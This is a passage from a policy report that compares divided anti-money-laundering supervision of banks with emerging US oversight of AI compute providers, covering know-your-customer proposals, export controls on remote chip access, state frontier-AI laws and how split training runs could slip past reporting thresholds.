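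Campaigners still thought the penalty was too small. Global Financial Integrity's *Standard Chartered Settlement Insufficient to Deter Illicit Activity at International Banks* (2012) points out that regulators had already put the bank under monitoring in 2004. Later events partly supported this criticism. In August 2014 the state fined the bank another $300 million for failing to fix its anti-money-laundering problems as the 2012 settlement required, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank To Suspend Dollar Clearing For High-Risk Clients* (2014). In 2019 OFAC identified another 9,335 transactions, worth about $438 million, that involved sanctioned people or countries. They ran from June 2009 to June 2014, so the bank was still processing such payments after it had settled with all of these authorities.

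The agencies did coordinate better in 2019. The bank settled with the Justice Department, OFAC, the Federal Reserve, New York and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and the Justice Department agreed to count part of what the bank paid the others toward its own fine. Overlapping agencies can limit double punishment without giving up their separate powers, but someone has to arrange it in each case.

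### The case for one supervisor

The most obvious benefit of a single supervisor is a single standard. One agency could decide what counts as a violation, train all its examiners the same way and correct those who judged similar banks differently. FinCEN can now do this only indirectly. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) called FinCEN a future "gatekeeper" for serious actions against banks because of its proposed 30-day notice procedure, but FinCEN's comments would not bind the regulators. Merging the agencies would also stop banks from choosing a charter in the hope of a more lenient examiner, as long as the merger included state regulators.

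A single agency could also combine records more easily. It would not need an agreement like the one that FinCEN and the CFTC took four years to negotiate. If it examined the transmitter, the two banks and the broker that the car-wash owner used, its staff could compare the four firms' files without asking another agency for permission.

A merger does not guarantee any of this. The IRS is a single agency, yet it kept inconsistent records and its own analysts delayed many referrals. Different offices of one large supervisor could treat similar firms differently, and outsiders might find those differences harder to notice than differences between agencies that publish separate figures.

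The third benefit is clear responsibility. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, a chapter on public administration, traces this argument to Herman Finer, who held in 1941 that democratic government depends on clear lines of command. When an IRS referral stalls, the IRS and FinCEN can each blame the other. With one agency in charge, Congress would at least know whose director to question. But that agency would have more reason to play down its mistakes, because no other supervisor could reveal them.

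### Moving the largest banks to FinCEN

The most detailed American plan for consolidation came from the banking industry. The Clearing House's *A New Paradigm* (2017) proposed that FinCEN take sole charge of BSA supervision for large, internationally active financial institutions. About 60 people, including current and former officials, bank compliance chiefs and consultants, had worked out the proposals at two meetings in 2016. *Testimony of Greg Baer* (2018), by the head of The Clearing House's association, describes The Clearing House as owned by 25 large commercial banks. Its members therefore had an interest in who examined them.

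Banks complained that examiners rewarded the wrong things. Examiners checked whether a bank followed its written procedures, while investigators cared whether its reports helped to catch criminals. Several banks said they had moved staff from units that looked for serious crime to jobs documenting compliance. *Greg Baer Testimony* (Baer, 2017) made the same point to Congress, arguing that large banks had moved away from risk-based work because law enforcement and national security officials did not grade them.

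Under the plan, FinCEN would do the following:

1. It would withdraw its delegation for the largest international institutions, including large money services businesses, and for others that raised important security or law enforcement issues.
2. It would build its own examination team, whose members would have the security clearances that bank examiners lacked.
3. It would set up an advisory group with officials from the FBI, the intelligence agencies, the State and Defense Departments and some financial regulators. The group would set priorities for each institution every year, review progress every quarter and oversee the examinations.

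The other regulators would keep supervising the remaining firms, and FinCEN would give them priorities for their examinations. Under the plan, the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence would also coordinate policy across the government.

The Clearing House thought FinCEN had been right to leave examination to others in the 1990s. There were more than 10,000 banks then and they were much alike, so FinCEN had no good way to pick out a few to examine itself. Large international banks have since become different enough from community banks that FinCEN could pick them out.

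Bank regulators would keep their own duty under the 1986 law even if the delegation were withdrawn, so withdrawal alone would not make FinCEN the only BSA supervisor. The Clearing House mentions that law as background, but its recommendation deals only with the delegation. Unless Congress changed the law, a large bank could face two BSA examinations instead of one.

#### What would banks and the government lose?

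The plan identifies funding as the main difficulty. It suggests that Congress could pay for the team, that the existing regulators could share the cost, or that FinCEN could charge the banks it examined, which would then pay their other regulators correspondingly less. As a second-best option, the regulators could lend examiners to a joint team that reported to FinCEN. This would be cheaper to start, but the examiners would still belong to the agencies whose habits the plan was meant to change.

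A bigger loss might be the regulator's knowledge of the bank. A regulator that examines a bank's loans, computer systems and management may notice that the bank is cutting compliance staff to save money or growing faster than its controls can handle. FinCEN's examiners would have to learn this separately or ask the regulator. Moving BSA supervision of all banks to FinCEN would therefore split the supervision of each bank and create a new gap between agencies.

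FinCEN would also find it hard to judge results as the plan intends, because records of which reports helped investigators are poor and a better examination team would not fix them. The advisory group might help with a few dozen large institutions if investigators used it to discuss individual cases.

A single supervisor's mistake would also reach every firm. Suppose three regulators supervise separate groups of banks, and each has a 30 percent chance of using a method that overlooks a new laundering technique. If their choices are independent, all three overlook it only 2.7 percent of the time. A single regulator with the same 30 percent chance would overlook it at every bank 30 percent of the time. The average share of banks affected is the same in both cases, but with three regulators, at least one usually gets it right and the others can learn from it. Having several agencies provides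 this advantage even when each bank has only one supervisor.

The trade-off is different for money transmitters. Under this plan, FinCEN could both examine and fine the large ones, which would lose little useful supervision from the IRS. But most check cashers and small agents would stay with the IRS, where the shortage of visits is worst. These businesses would gain more from a supervisor with enough examiners and the power to impose small fines, whether that is the IRS, FinCEN or a new agency.

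### The European Union's new authority

The European Union has chosen to centralize supervision of a small group of high-risk firms and leave the rest to national authorities. EU countries had long shared anti-money-laundering laws, but each applied them through its own supervisors, who could not operate across borders as easily as banks could.

The scandal at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, exposed this weakness. Roughly €200 billion passed through its small Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious and from Russia and other former Soviet states. Danish and Estonian supervisors later disagreed about which of them should have stopped it. Both had some responsibility for the bank, so each had a reason to expect the other to act.

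In 2024 the EU created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which began work in July 2025. At first, AMLA will directly supervise up to 40 financial firms or groups that operate in at least six EU countries and present a high risk of money laundering. It is due to choose them in 2027 and start supervising them in 2028. Its teams will include staff from national supervisors, which should preserve some of those supervisors' knowledge of the firms. AMLA will also coordinate the national authorities that supervise the remaining firms.

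Like The Clearing House's plan, the EU's approach starts with large international firms. The main difference is that the EU wrote AMLA's powers into legislation instead of relying on an existing agency to withdraw a delegation. As of late 2026, AMLA is still preparing and does not yet directly supervise any firm.

### Britain's choice for lawyers and accountants

The United Kingdom is instead changing how it supervises sectors with many small firms. Twenty-two professional bodies check whether lawyers and accountants comply with anti-money-laundering rules, and the tax authority supervises those who belong to none of these bodies. Some of the bodies also represent the professionals they supervise, so they may be reluctant to punish them.

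Britain first tried to make these supervisors more consistent by setting up an office in 2018 to oversee them. The office, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, repeatedly found that the quality of supervision varied. In October 2025 the government decided that the FCA should take over supervision of legal, accountancy, and trust and company service firms. It considered but rejected a single supervisor for every industry with anti-money-laundering duties. The tax authority will continue to supervise other businesses, including many money transmitters.

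Professional bodies have objected that a law firm would then answer to one regulator for its professional conduct and another for money laundering. FinCEN would create the same problem if it took over anti-money-laundering supervision of large banks. The problem may be worse for a small law firm, which has fewer people to deal with a second regulator.

The change depends on legislation, and by late 2026 the FCA had not taken over these firms. Neither the British nor the European reform has therefore produced results yet. AMLA's first year of direct supervision will end in late 2028 at the earliest, and its first examinations may mostly reveal problems that arose under the old supervisors.

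## Which US agencies oversee large-scale computing for AI today?

No US agency oversees large-scale computing for AI as a whole. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and since November 2026 it has also restricted what data centers abroad may do with those chips for Chinese customers. California regulates the companies that develop the most powerful models, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. But no law in force requires a cloud company to identify customers who rent enough US-based chips to train such a model.

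### Why compute providers?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Engineers measure it by the total number of operations or chips. Many developers cannot afford to buy enough chips, so they rent them from compute providers, such as the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed plan for using these companies as a checkpoint. They argue that the most capable models need so much compute that only a few companies can supply it. Those companies already record, for billing, how many hours each customer uses each type of chip. A provider can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas the government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad.

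Egan and Heim acknowledge several of the approach's limits. Some harmful models, including ones that could help design toxic chemicals, need so little compute that they would escape notice. More efficient training methods let developers do more with fewer chips. And if only the United States imposed such duties, customers who value privacy might rent compute in other countries.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

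Egan and Heim suggested that the KYC duties begin at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models in 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time. The government and industry would review the threshold regularly, lowering it if training became more efficient or raising it if society got better at handling the risks.

GPT-4 is commonly estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that were the threshold, a customer renting 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, would cross it in 23 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent, which would come on about day 12 and day 19. Real training runs often use only about 40 percent of a chip's capacity, and at that rate the customer would take close to two months to cross the threshold. The provider knows the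 chip-hours but not how efficiently the customer uses them, so the rules would have to specify whether to count the chips' full capacity or the operations actually performed.

Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases. Most customers use far less than the threshold, and those who need thousands of connected chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team first.

Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to:

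- collect the company's registration details and the names of its directors and senior managers
- identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it
- check these details against government registries
- ask what the compute is for, and whether the customer is renting it out to others
- watch for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a model but appears to be training one

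The provider would report only customers that matched the government's "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include being on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models use. A well-known American developer could apparently cross the threshold without being reported, although the provider would keep a record.

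Checking a customer's stated purpose would be difficult. Some cloud services encrypt a customer's work so that even the provider cannot see it, and Egan and Heim do not want providers reading customers' code. They suggest looking at how the chips are connected, which tends to differ between training a model and running one.

Customers could also split a project among several providers, much as money launderers split cash deposits. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, perhaps through a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. Because the providers are competitors, they would need to take care not to violate antitrust law.

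Under the proposal, a new unit in the Commerce Department would design, run and enforce the scheme, drawing on the expertise of other agencies, including FinCEN. The unit could make spot checks, impose penalties and order a provider to stop serving a customer. Compute providers would have duties like those of banks, but one unit would write and enforce the rules, whereas the Bank Secrecy Act divides that work among several agencies.

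### Commerce's unfinished cloud rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering only foreign customers of US cloud providers. The rule would require these providers and their foreign resellers to maintain customer identification programs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. According to National Law Review, Commerce could also restrict certain foreign customers' access, and providers would have to report foreigners training large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

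Under the proposal, a provider would have to report such training if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the training was happening. Willful blindness would count as knowledge, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

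Commerce does not seem to have finalized its proposed know-your-customer rule for AI cloud services in nearly three years. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew a separate draft rule, on worldwide permits for chip exports, in March 2026.

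The proposal also lost part of its legal basis. The customer identification duty came from an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2021. The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's order had also directed Commerce to make companies report large computing clusters in the United States, whether or not they rented the clusters out.

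### Export controls reach rented chips

BIS has gone further with compute abroad. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to stop such rentals.

An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already serving these customers have 90 days to get one, or until February 17, 2027.

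Exporters must keep records of how each data center verifies its customers' identity and ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They do not need the license for US-owned recipients if they send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parent companies, and the type and number of chips.

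"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Running at 40 percent of capacity, they would take about two years to perform the operations used to train GPT-4. The limit is therefore much stricter than Egan and Heim's threshold for customers who need results quickly. But it applies to capacity at one moment, so a customer willing to wait could stay below it indefinitely.

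The rule adds together compute at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and work as a single unit. The rule does not appear to add together the compute that one customer rents from several unconnected providers.

BIS can demand records and impose fines itself, without the referral that an IRS examiner needs. The maximum civil fine is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also cut a company off from American exports. Inspecting a data center abroad is harder, because BIS usually needs the host government's cooperation.

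#### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that authority.

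BIS now calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones. It also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule is easier to justify than its application to past conduct. BIS has long limited what buyers may do with exported goods, and the rule is written as a limit on chips, but companies had good reason to rely on BIS's earlier advice.

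In an unusual announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS still has to grant the licenses and enforce the rule.

Enforcement can also move between agencies, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected chip smuggling, then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted them. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until November 23, 2026.

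### What Congress may add

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit authority to require licenses for remote access to controlled chips and to punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would settle much of the argument over the November rule, but it went to the Senate Banking Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on January 3. A Senate version exists, but IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that it defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

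Two other bills have a better chance of passing because congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict both chip sales to China and the use of advanced chips by Chinese companies in overseas data centers. Neither was law as of December 4, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

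Nvidia and other companies had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia has said it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its location software. Tracking would show where a chip is but not who is renting it.

### Federal bodies without power over compute providers

The Commerce Department also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for security risks. The center works mainly through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot make a company submit a model or reveal who rents its chips.

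The Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, and its nuclear security staff have helped developers test whether models reveal dangerous weapons information. It has no general authority over the customers of commercial data centers. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require the department to run a mandatory testing program for advanced models, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. These requirements, too, would apply to developers rather than compute providers.

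The newest federal body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. The administration now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, but other reports name only the four leaders. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, which has most of the existing powers.

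Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and recommend what role the government should play. Its report is due within 120 days, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That deadline would fall around the start of February 2027. Trump's announcement did not state any enforcement powers for the force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Clayton, a former SEC chairman, has pointed to financial regulators' work with industry on risk models as an example.

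Five days before the announcement, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do. The accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses, did not sign it.

### State laws on frontier developers

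California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

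An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered compute providers, requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model and to be able to shut those customers off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the law he signed a year later left those duties out.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its terms are close to California's, but large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks' anti-money-laundering controls and fined Standard Chartered in 2012. The department will receive the reports, but the attorney general will handle court enforcement and can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to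 $3 million for later ones.

Illinois legislators have also taken up bills on frontier developers. Congress could override some of these state rules. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

### The overseers side by side

| Body | Whom it covers | What they must report | Power to inspect | Power to punish | Status |
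|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, export controls | Chip exporters and data centers abroad | License applications; monthly reports on some shipments | Records, and site checks abroad with local cooperation | Fines and loss of export rights; Justice prosecutes | In force |
| Commerce, 2024 cloud proposal | US cloud providers and foreign resellers | Foreign customers' training of some large models | Reviews of identification programs | Civil and criminal penalties | Proposed |
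| BIS, Chip Security Act | Suppliers of advanced chips sent abroad | Data on chips' location or inventory | Under existing export law | Under existing export law | Pending |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developers that agree to testing | Nothing compulsory | By agreement | None | Voluntary |
| Energy Department | Developers that cooperate | Nothing compulsory | By agreement | None | Voluntary; compulsory program proposed |
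| Super Intelligence Force | Federal agencies' AI work | Nothing from companies | None stated | None stated | Operating |
| California | Frontier developers | Safety incidents; large developers also publish safety plans | Reviews reports | Attorney general seeks penalties | In force |
| New York | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents and safety plans | Reviews filings | Attorney general seeks penalties | From January 1, 2027 |

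### Tasks that no agency has

Suppose a new company in California rents 20,000 H100s from a cloud provider in Virginia. Running them at 40 percent of capacity, the company would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. It would then have duties under California law, but the provider would not have to tell California, or anyone else, that the company existed. If the company did not come forward, the state might not find out until the company released a model or something went wrong.

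Sanctions law would bar the provider from knowingly serving anyone on the Treasury's blacklist, but it would not require the provider to identify every large customer. If the customer were Chinese, the November rule would still appear not to apply, because it depends on chips being exported, and these chips never left the country. The 2024 proposal would have covered a Chinese customer but not an American one.

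No agency is responsible for adding up what a customer rents from different providers. No one routinely examines how American compute providers check their customers, as bank examiners do for banks. A developer that trains models in its own data centers has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might monitor and record their own use, but thought that extending the scheme to them would probably require new legal authority.

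## Which lessons carry over to compute oversight, and which do not?

Separation of records is the BSA failure most likely to recur, because a developer can split a training run among several providers so that no agency sees all of it. The gap between examining and punishing could also recur, and something like it already exists in state AI laws. Companies would find it easier to choose between countries than between American agencies. With so few large providers, agencies could easily avoid clashing examination schedules. These judgments are inferences from the banking record, because no agency has yet examined compute providers the way BSA examiners check banks.

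### Who could fine a compute provider?

The IRS cannot fine money transmitters because the BSA rules leave penalties to FinCEN and the IRS has no statute of its own that authorizes them. BIS can demand records and impose fines itself, so it does not have this problem. The same problem would arise if the government gave the examinations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models but cannot compel anyone to do anything.

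The California and New York laws already divide oversight of AI developers between an office that receives safety reports and the attorney general, who seeks penalties. An official who suspects a report is false may therefore have to persuade another office to act, much as an IRS examiner does.

A compute agency would oversee only a few large companies, so it would deal with few referrals, but it might still be slow to handle them. IRS examiners made only about three referrals a month in the years that TIGTA studied, and many of those waited more than a year.

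Egan and Heim also take a lesson about penalties from banking. Regulators did not enforce the BSA's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, although customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim conclude that compute regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations.

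### The firms left over

The BSA spread from one industry to another, and a catch-all clause assigned every industry without a federal regulator to the IRS, whose main job is collecting taxes. Compute law has no such clause, but BIS, whose main job is controlling exports, could end up in a similar position. If Congress also asked it to check the American customers of American providers, BIS might do so only in the time left over from keeping chips out of China.

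Compute oversight is most likely to miss resellers, which buy cloud capacity and sell it on, and developers that own their data centers. A law that covered only the large cloud companies would leave both groups without a supervisor until a later rule assigned one.

The IRS's share of supervision was unmanageable partly because the businesses were hard to find, which would be less of a problem in compute oversight. The IRS had to search the yellow pages for liquor stores that cashed checks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that the largest AI training runs use well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. An agency could find most data centers of that size through their power supply, even if nobody had registered them.

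### Choosing a supervisor

A bank can choose its main supervisor because several agencies supervise much the same business under different charters, and some of them want to keep the fees that banks pay. American compute providers have no such choice, since a cloud company cannot escape export controls by applying for a different license.

Compute providers might be able to move some of their business abroad. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS (Heim and Egan, 2023), warns that American rules could lead customers to rent computing in less regulated countries. Providers might also transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. Data-protection laws and the need for fast connections would slow this at first, because some customers have to keep their computing close to home.

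Companies can also rearrange their operations to fit a rule. Morrison Foerster advises companies that own several data centers to consider whether to keep the computing they sell to Chinese companies separate from the rest. That may be a sensible way to comply with BIS's November rule, but it also shows that owners can partly decide the boundaries of a "data center".

A rich developer can also buy chips instead of renting them. If the law covered only providers, this developer would resemble the payments company that avoids frequent examinations by never becoming a bank.

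### State and federal schedules

The IRS and the states both had authority over money transmitters, and neither had to follow the other's examination schedule. As a result, they sometimes both examined one firm in the same year while neither examined another. Compute providers do not yet face this problem because state AI laws apply to developers, federal export rules apply mainly to chips, and neither sets up regular examinations of American cloud companies.

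For now, developers are more likely to face conflicting deadlines than conflicting examinations, since California and New York give them different amounts of time to report a safety incident. Examinations could conflict later if Congress imposed know-your-customer duties on compute providers and a state revived the similar duties in California's vetoed SB 1047. But federal and state officials could schedule examinations of a dozen providers in one meeting, which was never possible with check cashers.

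### A training run split three ways

Financial regulators each built a record system for their own purposes, then had to negotiate access to one another's. Compute records are becoming divided in the same way. BIS collects data on chip shipments, while the states collect safety plans and incident reports. None of these records shows how much computing one customer rents from all its providers.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law requires providers to report any customer that uses 10²⁶ or more. The developer splits the run among three providers, each of which reports to a different agency. It rents Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days and uses 40 percent of their capacity, as Heim and Egan assume in their comment to BIS.

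| Provider | Operations performed | Share of threshold | H100s needed | Operations at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | about 19,300 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| B | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | about 19,300 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| C | 3 × 10²⁵ | 30% | about 14,500 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 110% | about 53,000 | 2.75 × 10²⁶ |

If providers count the operations performed, none of them has anything to report. None even reaches the 50 percent mark that would trigger the first warning under Egan and Heim's scheme. All three agencies could therefore do their jobs perfectly and still not see a reportable run.

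Until recently, splitting a run this way would have been very difficult, because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. According to Kryś and colleagues, newer methods often cut this traffic by a factor of up to 500. The developers of INTELLECT-1 trained that model over the internet and synchronized the chips only once every 38 minutes. But models trained across continents by mid-2025 had only about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and did worse on tests than other models of similar size. Splitting a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations among rival providers would be much more ambitious than these projects.

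#### What a shared identifier and register would change

The usual remedy would be to give each customer a common identifier, such as the tax number on Egan and Heim's list of information to collect, and to pool the agencies' records in one register. The three agencies would need the register to compare the numbers they hold, and they would need the identifier because the register might otherwise list the developer under three slightly different names.

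Even together, they would fail if providers reported only customers above the threshold, because the register would contain no record of this developer. The providers have to report smaller customers too, and the result depends on how small:

| Providers report customers above | What the register receives | Total it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the threshold | Nothing | 0 |
| 35% | Records from A and B | 8 × 10²⁵ |
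| 25% | Records from all three | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Heim and Egan recommend that providers share information on customers "approaching" the threshold. In this example, this recommendation would work only if the rules treated a customer at 30 percent as approaching it.

A lower reporting level would make it harder, but not impossible, for a developer to avoid the register by splitting its compute use across providers. If providers reported every customer above 10 percent of the threshold, a developer would need at least 11 providers to exceed the threshold without appearing in the register. Providers would have to report more customers, but even the smallest of these customers would be spending about $35 million, at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023.

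The register would also have to be updated quickly. The developer's total would pass 10²⁶ on day 55 of the 60-day run. If the providers reported monthly, the first report would show that the developer had used just over half the threshold, which could prompt questions in time. Bank regulators have 45 days after each quarter ends to send FinCEN their figures. On that timetable, a run that began on January 1 and ended on March 1 might not appear in the register until May 15.

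Providers could catch this run without a register if they counted the operations their chips could have performed at full capacity. A and B would then each record 10²⁶ operations and have to report the developer. But providers would also have to report customers whose actual use was well below the threshold, and the developer could respond by adding a fourth provider.

BIS's limit on the number of chips would be harder to evade by splitting the work. Provider C's share alone needs about 19 times as many H100s as a foreign data center can offer Chinese companies without a license. To finish in 60 days without exceeding that limit at any site, the developer would need at least 71 unconnected data centers. No such limit applies to American customers, and one this low would affect many companies that are nowhere near training a leading model.

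#### What they would not change

A shared identifier would not help if the developer rented compute through three companies with three tax numbers. The register would have to link each company to its ultimate owner. Heim and Egan expected new federal rules on company ownership to make that information easy to obtain, but FinCEN exempted American companies from those rules in March 2025.

The register would also record only how much compute a customer had rented, not how the customer had used it. Egan and Heim note that developers' total use may be two to four times what the training itself requires, because they run experiments and discard failed attempts. A company listed at 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations might therefore have trained no model with more than 5.5 × 10²⁵, or might have used the compute to answer users' questions with a finished model.

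Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect split training runs under realistic assumptions about what they can observe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that this defense depends on each provider recognizing training on its own chips, and would fail if customers could disguise training as other work. The two positions are compatible, because the first describes what is possible if providers can classify the work and the second questions whether they always can. Either way, the least observant provider contributing to a register would limit how reliable it is.

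Finally, the register would miss chips that the developer owned itself or rented from a provider that did not report. An agency would still have to check the providers' figures and address any inaccuracies.

### A few large providers with good meters

Compute is much easier to oversee than money laundering because the market is concentrated in a few firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024 (Allison and Triolo, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024). By contrast, FinCEN estimates that federal agencies are responsible for checking the BSA compliance of nearly 369,000 firms and agents. One team could examine every large compute provider each year, so there is less need to spread the work among agencies.

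It also gives each provider more power. A regulator can close a check casher without much effect on anyone else, but cutting off a large cloud company would disrupt thousands of businesses. The providers also know far more about their systems than a new regulator would. Egan and Heim worry that this could lead to regulatory capture, and suggest that the government draw on outside researchers and on countries with more experience of AI regulation.

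Metering also helps, but mainly with the simplest task, where an examiner could compare a provider's reports with its bills, much as a BSA examiner compares currency reports with a cash ledger. Deciding whether a customer is suspicious, or is training a model rather than running one, takes the kind of judgment that makes missing SARs hard to find. BIS's new rule already requires some of this judgment. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online stores use to suggest products, so someone has to decide whether a Chinese customer is really using its chips for that.

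### No examiners to borrow

The best argument for dividing BSA work was that bank examiners were already visiting the banks. Nobody regularly visits cloud companies to check that they are sound, so no agency could add a compute check to an existing examination. In this respect, compute providers are more like money transmitters than like banks.

Egan and Heim note that the AI sector has no established bodies for policing access to cloud computing. This makes any oversight system slower to start, but it is a bigger problem if several agencies share the work, because each would have to recruit from the same small pool of people who understand large computing clusters. Borrowing staff from BIS or the Energy Department might help for a while, although the IRS's experience suggests that borrowed examiners do their own agency's work first.

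### Secrets, borders and moving thresholds

Bank customers expect privacy, but an AI developer may also fear that a leak would help its competitors. Allison and Triolo expect that providers would have to ask customers such things as how they test their models and whether hackers have broken in. Many of the answers would be hard to check and valuable to anyone who stole them.

Secrecy is therefore a reason to collect less information and to keep it in fewer places. Having providers report to one government register would be safer than having them share customer lists with each other, and Heim and Egan say that sending information only from industry to government could also ease antitrust concerns. Several agencies could still use the register, but each agency given access would add more people who might leak from it.

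Computing done abroad makes any domestic arrangement less effective, however well the agencies work together. Compute oversight has no equivalent of the international bodies that financial regulators can rely on. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. A separate group connects the financial intelligence units of 166 countries or territories.

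The United States relies instead on its control over chips. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for some chip exports to China, including that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. A Chinese buyer would then be screening users to carry out American policy, and American officials would have few ways to check how well it did this.

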